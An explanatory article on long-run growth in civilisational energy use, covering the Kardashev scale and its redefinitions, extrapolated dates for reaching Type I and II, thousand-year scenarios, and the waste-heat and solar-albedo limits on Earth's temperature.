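# Long-run energy growth: what a civilisation-scale transition would require in materials and time

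## How energy scales measure a civilisation

Long-run energy growth is the study of how much power a civilisation could come to use, over decades or millennia, and what it would have to build to do so. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) today, and the Sun emits roughly 19 trillion times as much. Engineers, economists and astronomers have described many futures in between, from a world where everyone uses energy at the American rate to a star surrounded by solar collectors. Each raises much the same practical questions: what materials it would take, where the waste heat would go, and how long construction would take.

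The usual measure is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they command the power of a planet, a star or a galaxy. The Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 for a purpose largely unrelated to forecasting, and later writers changed his definitions, often without saying so. Depending on the version, humanity either passed the first level about sixty years ago or would still need 8,500 times its current power to reach it.

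### Units

Energy is measured in joules, and power, the rate at which energy flows, is measured in watts, or joules per second. National statistics usually report energy per year, in exajoules (10^18 joules). Dividing by the 31.5 million seconds in a year converts this to average power, so one exajoule a year is about 0.032 terawatts (TW, 10^12 watts). A petawatt (PW) is 10^15 watts.

The difference between rated and average output matters most for solar power. A panel's rating is its output in full sun, marked with a "p" for peak. Night, cloud and slanting light reduce its average output over a year to between a fifth and a sixth of that rating. Supplying an average of 100 TW from panels would therefore require 500 to 600 TWp of capacity. Comparing solar capacity directly with the world's average power use overstates solar's contribution by a factor of about five.

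A quantity growing at a steady rate doubles in about 70 years divided by the yearly percentage. World energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025 and by an average of 1.4% a year over the preceding decade, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Supply would double in about 41 years at the first rate and about 50 at the second (author's calculation).

Mineral reserves are what miners can extract at a profit today. The Energy Institute defines them as quantities recoverable "with reasonable certainty" under existing economic and geological conditions. Resources also include known or likely deposits that nobody can yet mine profitably. A higher price or a better process adds to reserves without changing the amount of ore underground. Reserve figures are therefore useful for estimating what the industry can do in the next few decades, but much less useful for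 estimating what a planet contains.

### What humanity uses now

World energy supply reached 600.31 exajoules in 2025, the first year above 600. That is an average of 19.0 TW (author's calculation, like the other conversions to watts below), or 2.3 kilowatts per person, about the draw of an electric kettle running continuously. The figure includes energy used by factories, freight and power stations as well as homes. Supply per person is 8.6 kilowatts in the United States, 3.6 in China, 0.85 in India and 0.45 across Africa.

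These figures are for primary energy, which is energy in the form in which it first enters the economy, such as coal, crude oil or reactor heat. Electricity is a smaller flow, and much of it comes from burning primary fuels. Nuclear plants supplied 8.8% of the world's electricity in 2025. The Energy Institute's accounts imply that they generated about 10.2 exajoules, so total generation was about 116 exajoules, or 3.7 TW on average (author's calculation).

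Solar panels burn no fuel, so statisticians must choose how to count their primary energy. One method records the fossil fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity. The other, the physical energy content method, records the electricity itself. The Energy Institute switched from the first to the second in 2025 because the old method included conversion losses that never took place. For plants that first produce heat, the new method counts that heat, assuming fixed efficiencies of 33% for nuclear and concentrating solar plants and 10% for geothermal plants. A unit of electricity therefore counts as one unit of primary energy if it comes from a solar panel, wind turbine or dam, about three if it comes from a nuclear reactor, and ten if it comes from a geothermal plant. Under this method, Iceland, which relies heavily on geothermal heat, shows more than five times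 as much primary energy per head as Japan.

The choice also changes the world total. Wind, solar panels and dams generated about 36 exajoules in 2025. If the statisticians had instead counted the fuel a fossil plant of 40% efficiency would need to generate the same electricity, the entry would have been 90 exajoules, and humanity's total would have been 1.7 TW higher with no change in actual use (author's calculation). The Energy Institute also counts only commercially traded fuels, so it leaves out gathered firewood and dung and understates energy use in poor countries. Because of these accounting differences, 20 TW is a fair round number, and quoting a second decimal place would add little useful precision.

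Comparing the primary energy of a fossil-fuelled present with that of an electric future can mislead, because most of today's 20 TW does nothing useful. Fossil fuels supplied 86% of primary energy in 2025, but roughly two-thirds of their energy is lost during combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025*. Phil MacDonald of the think tank Ember, in a foreword to the Energy Institute's review, applies the same fraction to the whole of global supply. That leaves six or seven terawatts for uses such as transport, lighting and heating. MacDonald also notes that an electric vehicle needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol equivalent. A world running on 100 TW of solar electricity would have five times today's primary energy, but it could have about fifteen times today's useful energy if its machines wasted little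 (a rough estimate by the author).

### Kardashev's question

In "Transmission of information by extraterrestrial civilizations", Kardashev considered how powerful a radio transmission from another civilisation would have to be for the telescopes of the 1960s to detect it. A signal broadcast in all directions weakens with the square of the distance, so the required power was enormous. A society would need more than the Earth's power supply to send much information across the Galaxy this way, but a star's output would be enough.

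He sorted possible senders into three types. The numbers and quoted words below come from the passage that Ćirković (2016) reproduces in a review of the scale's first half-century, with Kardashev's ergs per second converted to watts:

- Type I, "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth": 4 × 10^12 W.
- Type II, "a civilization capable of harnessing the energy radiated by its own star": 4 × 10^26 W.
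- Type III, a civilisation with a whole galaxy's energy at its disposal: 4 × 10^37 W.

Kardashev's Type I described humanity in his own time. His figure of 4 TW was close to actual world energy use, which was a little under 5 TW in 1965. Nielsen (2014) stresses in *What Kardashev Really Said* that this is why the paper has Types II and III transmit while Type I civilisations like ours listen. Kardashev also estimated when humanity might reach the higher types, assuming growth of 1% a year, but he called his estimates tentative. Valentin Ivanov, an astronomer at the European Southern Observatory, told Space.com that the classification was "almost an afterthought of that paper" (Bartels, *The Kardashev scale*).

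The definitions are imprecise, as Nielsen also points out. "Its own star" might be a red dwarf or a supergiant, and the Type II wattage fits neither. It is also unclear whether a civilisation that produced a star's worth of power by some other means would count as Type II. Ćirković holds that the numbers were never literal, since most stars are dimmer than the Sun, and that each milestone matters relative to what is available around a civilisation. The problem mostly disappears for questions about humanity's own future, because the only star to consider is the Sun, whose output is well known (3.8 × 10^26 W).

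### Sagan's decimals and the moving first rung

The American astronomer Carl Sagan found three types too coarse and proposed decimal subdivisions in *The Cosmic Connection* (1973). A Type 1.0 civilisation would use 10^16 watts for interstellar communication, a Type 1.1 would use 10^17, and so on, with humanity at about 0.7. He described the gap between neighbouring types as "a factor of about ten billion in each instance", which is true of his own scale, but Kardashev's Type I and Type II differ by a factor of a hundred trillion. Sagan had raised Type I from 4 × 10^12 to 10^16 watts without giving a reason.

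He printed the steps and left the equation to others. Later writers supplied it, and it goes by his name anyway:

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

The formula is K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts. For 20 TW, P is 2 × 10^13 and its logarithm is 13.30, so K = 0.73. Ćirković used 17.7 TW for 2012 and got 0.72.

The scale is logarithmic, so each tenth of a point represents a tenfold increase in power, and a doubling adds only 0.03. Humanity, at 0.73, would have to multiply its power by 500 to reach 1.0. On the updated scale in Gray's essay *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021), humanity stood at 0.58 in 1800, 0.61 in 1900 and 0.71 in 2000. That rise of 0.13 over two centuries of industrialisation represents a twentyfold increase in power.

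Gray kept Sagan's spacing and extended the scale in both directions. Its whole numbers, 0 to 4, stand for 10^6, 10^16, 10^26, 10^36 and 10^46 watts, which roughly match the power available to large organisms, planets, stars, galaxies and the observable universe. The lowest, a megawatt, is about twice what an active blue whale uses. On this scale, a civilisation that captured all the Sun's light would rate 2.06.

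Meanwhile other authors had started to read "Type I" as mastery of a planet. The physicist Michio Kaku, whom Nielsen quotes, defines it as using all the sunlight that strikes the planet. For the Earth that is about 1.7 × 10^17 W at the top of the atmosphere, seventeen times Sagan's figure. The historian George Basalla used the same criterion and wrote that the Earth has "not quite reached" it, which is a generous description of the shortfall:

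| Definition of Type I | Threshold | K | Humanity at 20 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kardashev (1964): the Earth's power use at the time | 4 × 10^12 W | 0.66 | 5 times past it |
| Sagan (1973): a round number | 10^16 W | 1.00 | 500 times short |
| Kaku (2008): all sunlight striking the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 W | 1.12 | 8,500 times short |

Nielsen complains that readers can no longer tell which definition an author has in mind, though he does not object to the newer definitions themselves. The table shows how much the choice matters. Sagan's threshold is nine doublings from today's level, and Kaku's is thirteen. Reaching Kaku's would also leave no sunlight for forests, crops or weather, which makes it an odd target for people who want to keep living on the planet. Sagan's has no physical significance, but it is unambiguous and most current work uses it.

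### Five reference levels

A type number hides too much to be useful for engineering, and plain wattages do better. Five of them span the range.

| Level | Multiple of today | K | Per person, for ten billion people | Compared with sunlight reaching the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW (today) | 1 | 0.73 | 2 kW | 0.01% |
| 100 TW | 5 | 0.80 | 10 kW | 0.06% |
| 1 PW | 50 | 0.90 | 100 kW | 0.6% |
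| 10 PW (Sagan's Type I) | 500 | 1.00 | 1 MW | 6% |
| 3.8 × 10^26 W (the Sun) | 19 trillion | 2.06 | 38 PW | 2.2 billion times |

*The multiples, K values, amounts per person and comparisons with sunlight are the author's calculations.*

The 100 TW level is the least exotic because demand could reach it through the spread of existing energy use, without any new kind of demand. Ten billion people using energy at the present American rate of 8.6 kW each would need 86 TW, so 100 TW corresponds to a populous world living much as rich countries do now. Such a world might need less primary energy, since much of the energy Americans use is lost as waste heat.

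At 1 PW, each person would use about twelve times as much power as an American does today. The world would need the full output of a one-gigawatt power station for every ten thousand people. Household appliances could not use that much, so a petawatt implies some large new use, such as industry or computing on a scale far larger than the present economy.

Ten petawatts is equivalent to one gigawatt power station per thousand people. At this scale the planet's heat balance also starts to matter, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as waste heat, and 10 PW is 6% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

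The step from 10 PW to the Sun's whole output is a factor of 38 billion, and no step below it is comparable. Shared among ten billion people, the Sun's output would give each person about 1,900 times what all of humanity uses now, or nearly four times the power of one of Sagan's Type I civilisations. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so collecting the rest would require a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors orbiting the Sun. Going from 10 PW to the Sun's output takes 35 doublings, about fifteen times as many as the 2.3 needed to go from 20 to 100 TW (author's calculation), although Type II is often described as the next stage after Type I.

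### Is power the right thing to measure?

Many people doubt that the Kardashev scale is a good measure of a civilisation. Scientific American's *What is the Kardashev scale, and can we climb it?* calls it an "interesting but flawed gauge" of a civilisation's growth. The article reports two complaints: that the scale considers only energy use, and that it treats endless growth as progress. Ivanov told the magazine that the second flaw reflects the involvement of radio astronomers, for whom "bigger is better".

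The serious version of the criticism is that a civilisation moves down the scale when it learns to do the same things with less energy, even though most people would say it had advanced. This already happens. Energy supply per head in the United Kingdom fell by 26% between 2015 and 2025, according to the Energy Institute, though some of the fall may reflect factories moving abroad. Over the past 75 years the world economy grew 14-fold while energy demand grew six-fold, so each joule now supports more than twice as much output.

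Several people have proposed scales that measure something other than energy. Sagan suggested adding a letter for the information a civilisation holds, starting with A for a million bits and rising tenfold with each letter. The cosmologist John Barrow ranked civilisations by how small a structure they can manipulate. Gray's scheme has companion scales for information, population and the mass of everything built. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a survey of possible signs of alien technology, introduces Kardashev's and Barrow's scales together.

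In his chapter of a Soviet collection published in English as *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (Kaplan, 1971), Kardashev defined a civilisation by its ability to acquire, analyse and apply information. He named the quantity of information and its growth rate as the main measures of development. He estimated that scientific and technical information doubled about every 10 years and power resources about every 25. If both rates held for a century, information would grow a thousandfold and power sixteenfold, so the two measures would soon diverge widely. He still expected advanced civilisations to use mass and energy "on a gigantic scale".

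The physical argument for that expectation starts from free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. Any complex system that sustains itself, whether a cell, a city or a data centre, has to take in free energy continually and shed heat, or it runs down. Better engineering lowers the energy a given task requires but cannot lower it to zero, so a civilisation that does vastly more will at some point need more power. Over the past 75 years, efficiency improved a great deal, yet total energy use rose six-fold. The argument is sound, but it sets only a minimum for energy use. It does not show that a society using ten times the power is ten times as advanced, or that any society will choose to grow.

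Ćirković defends the scale more narrowly, as a practical guide to what a search might detect. Power suits that purpose because large flows of energy are visible from far away, whatever they are used for. A similar defence works for questions about materials and time, because the amount of silicon or steel a power supply needs depends on how many watts it provides and with what technology, not on how clever the civilisation is.

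## Growth arithmetic and long-range scenarios

Most published dates for humanity's arrival at a higher Kardashev type come from one line of algebra. If power starts at P₁ and grows by a fraction g each year, it reaches P₁(1 + g)^t after t years. Setting this equal to a target P₂ and taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

t = ln(P₂ / P₁) / ln(1 + g)

At a constant growth rate, the number of years needed to reach a target power is the natural logarithm of the ratio of target to current power, divided by the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor. Ten petawatts, for example, is 500 times today's 20 TW, and the natural logarithm of 500 is 6.21. At 2% a year, the divisor is ln(1.02), or 0.0198, so reaching ten petawatts would take 314 years.

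| Target, starting from 20 TW | 1% a year | 2% | 3% | 7% | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TW | 162 years | 81 | 54 | 24 | 2.3 |
| 1 PW | 393 | 198 | 132 | 58 | 5.6 |
| 10 PW (Sagan's Type I) | 625 | 314 | 210 | 92 | 9.0 |
| 3.8 × 10^26 W (the Sun) | 3,073 | 1,544 | 1,034 | 452 | 44 |

*Author's calculations. The last column is also the number of doublings to each target.*

Kardashev assumed 1% annual growth, and most later forecasters have used between 1.5% and 3%. The 7% column reflects the post-war boom. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere: Luminosity and mass as limits to growth*, Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025) note that the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner used that rate in 1975 because it fit the data of the time. They put more recent growth at around 2%. Yearly doubling comes from proposals for automated factories that build more factories.

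The starting point has little effect, since beginning from 19 TW instead of 20 adds only five years at 1% growth. The target matters more. Each extra factor of ten adds 231 years at 1% and 116 years at 2%. Small changes in the growth rate can matter about as much. Slowing from 2% to 1.5% delays reaching 10 PW by 104 years, nearly as much as a tenfold higher target would at 2%.

Growth at a steady percentage also means building more capacity each year. At 2% growth, a 1 PW civilisation adds 20 TW a year, which is as much as humanity uses now. At 10 PW it adds 200 TW a year, on top of replacing whatever wears out. Growing at the same rate from today's use, it would take about 1,509 years to reach half the Sun's output and another 35 to reach all of it (author's calculations).

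### Dates for Type I and Type II

In 1964, Kardashev calculated that humanity's power use, starting from 4 TW and growing 1% a year, would match the Sun's output in 3,200 years and that of 100 billion such stars in 5,800. The formula confirms both figures. In a passage quoted in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024), he conceded that they looked "inordinately high" but saw "no reasons" to expect much slower growth. He later gave a higher rate in the Soviet collection, a doubling of power resources every 25 years. That is 2.8% a year, which would have cut the 3,200 years to under 1,200 (author's calculation).

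Millis (2011), in *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, set out to estimate when humanity could spare enough energy to launch an interstellar mission. He calculated that yearly changes in world energy production from 1980 to 2007 averaged 1.89%, with a standard deviation of 1.73 percentage points. Growth at that average rate from 16 TW in 2007 would reach Type I in 2390 and Type II in 3652.

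His Type I was meant to be all the sunlight reaching the Earth, but the figure he used, 2.1 × 10^16 W, is only about an eighth of that. He multiplied the area of the Earth's disc by an average flux of 164 watts per square metre, but the flux of direct sunlight above the atmosphere is about 1,360. His method gives the year 2351 with Sagan's threshold and 2502 with the full 1.7 × 10^17 W (author's calculations).

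Millis's error range is much wider than any of these differences. Adding one standard deviation to the growth rate brings Type I forward to 2209, and subtracting one pushes it back to 6498. But the standard deviation is arguably the wrong measure of uncertainty, because it describes variation between single years, which mostly cancels out over four centuries. If the years were independent, 27 years of data would be enough to estimate the average to within about 0.33 percentage points, and the range would shrink to roughly 2330–2470 (author's calculation). This narrower range assumes that the next four centuries will resemble 1980 to 2007, which is uncertain.

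Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding the Great Filter*, tried to improve on simple extrapolation by projecting each energy source separately. They assumed that fossil fuel use grows until 2030 and then falls to 1% of its peak by 2050, in line with climate targets. They had renewables grow at 2.17% a year, their average from 1971 to 2018. A nuclear growth rate was harder to choose because nuclear power had grown by an average of 7.53% a year over the same period but by only 0.55% between 1998 and 2017. They used 2.47%, the rate in the most favourable case published by the International Energy Agency. Under these assumptions, humanity reaches 10^16 W in 2371.

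The fossil-fuel part of this model takes up much of the paper but has almost no effect on the projected date. Fossil fuels are nearly gone by 2050, so the date depends on two growth rates compounding for another 321 years. Total power grows at about 1.8% a year over the whole period from 2018 (author's calculation). Jiang and colleagues criticise an earlier estimate of 2347 as too simple and somewhat optimistic, but their refinements moved the date by only 24 years, to 2371. They say this date is probably on the early side.

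They also report that Michio Kaku expects 3% growth to bring Type I in 100 to 200 years. That is too soon. At that rate, reaching even Sagan's lower threshold would take 210 years from today's level. Kaku himself defines Type I as using all the sunlight striking the Earth, which would take about 306 years (author's calculation).

A newer forecast, *From Earthbound to Stars* (Jiang and Das, 2025), has a more serious problem, because its headline date for Type I is inconsistent with its own growth rate. The paper predicts Type I in about 2271 and Type II between 3200 and 3500. It reports four simulations, combining two thresholds with two growth rates for nuclear power. At 1.04% a year, raising the threshold from 10^16 to 2.03 × 10^17 W delays Type I from 2944 to 3235, as the formula requires. At 1.57%, the same change makes it earlier, moving it from 2636 to 2271, which is impossible because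 a quantity growing at a fixed rate cannot reach a higher level before a lower one. Starting from 2636, it should reach the higher threshold about 193 years later, in 2829 (author's calculation). The paper attributes the early date to a higher growth rate, but the rate is 1.57% in both cases.

Their Type II dates have even less support. They concede that they have no "comprehensive theoretical foundation" for projecting that transition, and reaching Type II by those dates would require growth of 1.7% to 2.3% a year to continue for roughly another millennium (author's calculation).

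| Forecast | Yearly growth | Type I threshold | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kardashev | 1% | 4 × 10^12 W | already reached in 1964 | about 5160 |
| Kaku | 3% | 1.7 × 10^17 W | in 100–200 years | in a few thousand years |
| Millis | 1.89% | 2.1 × 10^16 W | 2390 | 3652 |
| Jiang and colleagues | about 1.8% overall | 10^16 W | 2371 | no date |
| Jiang and Das | 1.57% for nuclear | 2.03 × 10^17 W | 2271 | 3200–3500 |

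Millis's date of 2390 and Jiang and colleagues' date of 2371 are close because both studies used growth of just under 2%, drawn largely from the same few decades of energy statistics. The two estimates are therefore not fully independent.

Extrapolation can show what a growth rate implies, for instance that 3% growth would not reach 10 PW this century, but it cannot show that any rate will last. Millis defended a constant rate by arguing that future discoveries of energy sources are as easy to assert as future shortages. That is a fair reason to favour neither assumption, but it is weak support for extrapolating 27 years of data over the next 1,645. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere: Strategies for Observing Technosignatures on Terrestrial Exoplanets* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis, 2025) adds that such projections tend to ignore how technology and human societies shape each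 other.

### The rest of this century

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *2060*, chose an end date close enough for economic and population forecasts to exist. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate a country's energy use from economic, population and climate data, using data from 66 countries. GDP mattered about six times as much as population, the next most important variable. They then fed in forecasts for 42 major countries and used a separate statistical model to project those countries' share of world energy use.

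The result for 2060 is 928 to 940 exajoules, or 29 to 30 TW, which puts humanity at 0.747 on Sagan's scale. Growth from 2020 averages about 1.1% a year (author's conversions), but the forecast is nearly linear, so the percentage growth rate falls as the total rises. Forty years of data can fit either linear or exponential growth fairly well, but the two diverge enormously over long periods. If power kept growing by 1.1% a year after 2060, it would reach 10 PW in about 530 years. If it kept adding the same amount each year, about 0.27 TW, it would take about 37,000 years (author's calculations).

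The narrow range of 928 to 940 exajoules is a poor measure of the projection's overall uncertainty. It comes from running the model under several shared socioeconomic pathways, the standard scenarios climate researchers use for how society might develop over the century. Only the climate inputs came from these pathways, while the GDP and population forecasts came from the OECD and the United Nations. The model gives climate variables little weight, so changing them hardly affected the result. The projected share of the 42 countries had a relative uncertainty of 50% by around 2045.

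The model reproduced observed energy use very accurately in data held back from training, but those data came from the same decades as the training data. A random forest also cannot predict more energy use for a country than the highest figure in its training data, because it averages outcomes from that data. This limit may be tolerable for projections to 2060, but it makes the method unsuitable for questions about petawatt-scale energy use.

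Zhang and colleagues extended the trend to 2100 and got 34 TW. They also tried an optimistic case in which fusion power arrives around 2060 and speeds up growth as much as the Second Industrial Revolution did. That gave 52 TW (both figures are the author's conversions from their Kardashev values), which is about half of 100 TW.

Energy-system models cover the same period but start from demand. Modellers make assumptions about population, income, technology and policy, then calculate how much energy people would want and which sources would supply it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses emissions scenarios of this kind, which generally run to 2100. The same storylines can lead to very different energy totals, because a rich world might use energy sparingly or wastefully and a poor one might stay poor. People use these scenarios to explore what would follow from a set of choices,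 without claiming that any one of them will come true.

If energy use grew from 19 TW in 2025 at the past decade's average rate of 1.4% a year, it would reach about 54 TW in 2100. Reaching 100 TW by then would take 2.2% a year (author's calculations), which is faster than recent growth but not outlandish. Reaching a petawatt (1,000 TW) by the same date would take 5.4% a year.

### Ten futures a thousand years away

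Haqq-Misra and colleagues looked much further ahead, imagining ten scenarios for Earth's civilisation 1,000 years from now without assuming a growth rate at the outset. They wanted to give astronomers a wider range of ideas about what an alien civilisation might look like.

They began with general morphological analysis, which lists the possible values of a few broad factors, forms every combination and discards the ones that make no sense. Three factors described society: whether resources are scarce, who rules, and whether people organise themselves in hierarchies. These gave 16 combinations. Five more factors described technology, including how far it overlaps with the living world and how it spreads through space. These gave 360 combinations. Pairing each social combination with each technological one gave 5,760 possible futures.

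The authors then scored each pair of values for consistency. Rule by one person, for example, is inconsistent with widely shared power. This left three kinds of society and eleven kinds of technology, or 33 combinations. They judged 16 of these compatible and merged similar ones, leaving ten. Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafted descriptions and arguments for and against each pairing, but the authors made the judgements and corrected some of its mistakes.

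For each future they wrote a history, placed populations on the planets and worked out how people there would meet needs such as food and safety. From this they derived land use, industry and pollution. They acknowledge that another team could follow the same steps and arrive at different futures.

| Scenario | Population | Power | Growth after 1,000 years | Region used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 400 million | 1 TW | none | Earth |
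| Restoration | 4 billion | 10 TW | none | Earth |
| Golden Age | 10 billion | 25 TW | none | Venus to Neptune |
| Ouroboros | 30 billion | 60 TW | cycles of growth and collapse | Earth and Moon |
| Big Brother is Watching | 30 billion | 60 TW | 0.12% a year | Venus to Neptune |
| Out of Eden | 30 billion | 60 TW | none | Mercury to the edge of the solar wind |
| Transhumanism | 40 billion | 100 TW | none | Venus to the Kuiper belt |
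| Wild West | 100 billion | 250 TW | 0.26% a year | Earth to the asteroid belt |
| Sword of Damocles | 200 billion | 600 TW | 0.35% a year | Venus to the Kuiper belt |
| Deus Ex Machina | 200 trillion | 320 PW | 0.98% a year | Mercury to the edge of the solar wind |

*Power converted by the author from joules a year and rounded.*

Nine of the ten futures use less than a petawatt. The exception is Deus Ex Machina, the only one to pass Type I and the only one to grow at close to Kardashev's 1%. In it, sentient artificial intelligences leave Earth to the humans and build across the rest of the solar system. The study concludes that rapid growth for a millennium is plausible but not a necessary part of human futures.

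Haqq-Misra and colleagues say they cannot rank the scenarios by likelihood, so this result does not imply a one-in-ten chance of passing Type I. Calculating a probability by counting scenarios would treat all those that happened to remain after the sorting as equally likely.

The energy figures also rest on a strong assumption, that each person uses 75 gigajoules a year, or 2.4 kilowatts, which is almost exactly today's world average. The reasoning was that new uses of energy and better efficiency might cancel out. All the growth in the table therefore comes from population, and the scenarios don't test whether people might want more energy each. At present American use per head, every figure would be about 3.6 times larger. Even then, Sword of Damocles would reach only about 2.3 PW, so nine futures would still stay below Type I (author's calculation).

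The assumption fits Deus Ex Machina less well. The civilisation in that scenario has parts of a Dyson swarm that capture a large fraction of the Sun's energy, yet the 320 PW in its energy accounts is less than a billionth of the Sun's output. If the swarm exists as described, the energy figure is far too low.

### Expansion without energy growth

Readers of Kardashev often assume that a civilisation must spread through space as its energy use rises. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis separate the two. They plot each civilisation's yearly energy use against the radius of the region from which it can draw resources. The Kardashev types then fall roughly on a rising line, which they call the "luminosity limit", the most energy a civilisation could collect from starlight within a given radius:

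E_max ≈ 10^13.4 × R^1.5

Here E_max is in joules a year and R is in metres. For the Earth's radius, the formula gives about 13 PW (author's conversion). In the paper, the line is a ceiling that no civilisation living on starlight could quite reach, because every conversion of energy loses some useful work. Exceeding it would mean drawing on the mass of stars directly.

All ten scenarios lie below the line, most of them far below. Ouroboros, Big Brother is Watching and Out of Eden use the same amount of energy, but the radius of the largest is about 50,000 times that of the smallest. The paper takes this as a sign that expansion and energy growth may be only loosely linked. The scenarios are weaker evidence than they appear, because their energy use depends on population alone. Moving a billion people from Earth to Neptune's moons adds nothing to the total, though heating, transport and life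 support would presumably take much more energy there.

The formula comes from a straight line on logarithmic axes between Type I, with the radius of the Earth, and Type IV, with the radius of the observable universe. Between those points it need not match what is physically available. A complete Dyson swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would capture all the Sun's light, about 8,000 times what the formula allows for that radius (author's calculation). The line is therefore useful for comparing civilisations, but it is not a hard limit.

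The swarm nevertheless supports their broader point that a civilisation's power use and its spread through space can grow separately. A civilisation could settle the outer planets with little more power than humanity uses today, and it could use a swarm to raise its power 19 trillion times without expanding beyond Earth's orbit.

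## Heat, sunlight and land as limits on Earth

Nearly all the energy people use turns into heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it to space. At 20 TW of energy use, this heat raises the planet's average temperature by about 0.01 °C. At 10 PW, the level of Sagan's Type I civilisation, heat from nuclear energy would raise it by about 6 °C, not counting any warming from carbon dioxide. Solar power adds less heat, but panels covering all the Earth's land would deliver only about 6 PW.

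### How used energy becomes heat

A car engine turns some of the energy in its fuel into motion and sheds the rest through the radiator and exhaust. Brakes, tyres and air resistance then turn the motion into heat. Electricity also ends up as heat. A room's walls absorb the light from a lamp and warm slightly, and a computer chip gives off almost all the power it draws as heat. A little energy stays stored for a time, for example in smelted aluminium or water pumped uphill, and a little escapes to space as light or radio waves.

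A machine that converts energy E into work with efficiency η immediately releases (1 − η)E as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put this immediate loss at half or more of the energy society uses, and treat waste heat as roughly equal to total energy use. This approximation is better than their figure suggests, because the useful work also ends up as heat. An efficient machine needs fewer joules for a job, but each joule it uses still warms the planet. Even if an invention cut the heat per unit of power tenfold, 2% annual growth in power use would cancel the gain in 116 years (author's calculation).

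The amount of new heat that energy use adds at the Earth's surface depends on the source. Burning coal or splitting uranium adds heat because that energy would otherwise have stayed stored for millions of years. Wind and falling water would have turned their energy into heat through friction anyway, so a turbine mostly changes where that happens.

### The heat balance from 20 TW to 10 PW

A warmer body radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If people add heat at the surface, the Earth warms until its extra radiation carries the addition away. Balbi and Lingam write the balance as:

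(S / 4)(1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴

- S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre. The division by 4 spreads it over the whole globe, whose surface is four times the area of the disc that intercepts the light.
- A is the albedo, the fraction of sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3.
- Q is waste heat in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface.
- τ (tau) is the fraction of the surface's radiation that in effect escapes. It stands for the greenhouse effect, and for the present Earth it is about 0.61 (author's calculation).
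- σ (sigma) is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.
- T is the average surface temperature in kelvins, now about 288 (15 °C).

Solving for the warming ΔT above the starting temperature T₀ gives:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^¼ − 1]

The Earth absorbs an average of 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, and the warming depends on how waste heat compares with that figure. Ten petawatts spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres is 19.6 watts per square metre, or 8.2% of absorbed sunlight. Because the heat the Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, the temperature rises by only about a quarter of that percentage. A 2.0% rise from the average surface temperature of 288 K is 5.8 °C.

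| Power from nuclear or fossil sources | Waste heat per square metre | Warming, greenhouse effect fixed | Warming with Budyko's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0.04 W | 0.01 °C | 0.02 °C |
| 100 TW | 0.2 W | 0.06 °C | 0.09 °C |
| 1 PW | 2.0 W | 0.6 °C | 0.9 °C |
| 10 PW | 19.6 W | 5.8 °C | 9.0 °C |

*Author's calculations.*

The last column includes one feedback, from water vapour. Warm air holds more of this greenhouse gas, so the planet's radiation rises more slowly with temperature than the simple equation implies. In 1969, the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko fitted a straight line to the relationship between radiation and temperature. Kleidon (2020) uses the same line in *Physical limits of wind energy within the atmosphere*, with a slope of 2.17 watts per square metre for each degree. The slope in Balbi and Lingam's equation is about 3.3, so including water vapour increases the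 warming by roughly half.

Balbi and Lingam cite 2.7 watts per square metre for the heating caused by greenhouse gases people have already added, nearly seventy times today's waste heat. Waste heat would reach that level at about 1.4 PW (author's calculation). A civilisation using 100 TW could therefore ignore the global effect of its waste heat, provided it had stopped emitting carbon dioxide.

### Why solar panels also warm the planet

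Solar power also adds heat to the Earth, because panels are dark and absorb light that the ground beneath them would have reflected to space. That light ends up as heat, partly in the panel and partly wherever people use the electricity. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, treat solar power as free of this problem because the sunlight was arriving anyway, and call solar-powered computing "thermodynamically safe".

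Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfectly black panel on a planet with an albedo of 0.3 causes only 30% as much heating as a nuclear source of the same power. They call this a lower bound because it assumes the panel converts all the light it absorbs. For a real panel the rule is:

extra heat = electricity × (ground reflectivity − panel reflectivity) / efficiency

To supply 10 PW of electricity at 20% efficiency, solar panels must receive 50 PW of sunlight. If the panels reflect 5% of that sunlight and the ground they cover used to reflect 30%, the Earth absorbs an extra 12.5 PW. Averaged over the globe, this is 24.5 watts per square metre, which would cause about 7 °C of warming, more than in the nuclear case above.

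The result depends heavily on both assumptions. The table uses round values for the ground and assumes the panel reflects 5% of sunlight. Its last row uses the theoretical maximum efficiency of a panel with two light-absorbing layers, about 46% according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, an essay on how fast a solar-powered economy could expand.

| Panel efficiency | Open sea (reflects 6%) | Forest or dark cropland (15%) | Planetary average (30%) | Bright desert (40%) |
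|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 PW | 5 PW | 12.5 PW | 17.5 PW |
| 25% | 0.4 PW | 4 PW | 10 PW | 14 PW |
| 46% | 0.2 PW | 2.2 PW | 5.4 PW | 7.6 PW |

*Extra heat from 10 PW of solar electricity. Author's calculations.*

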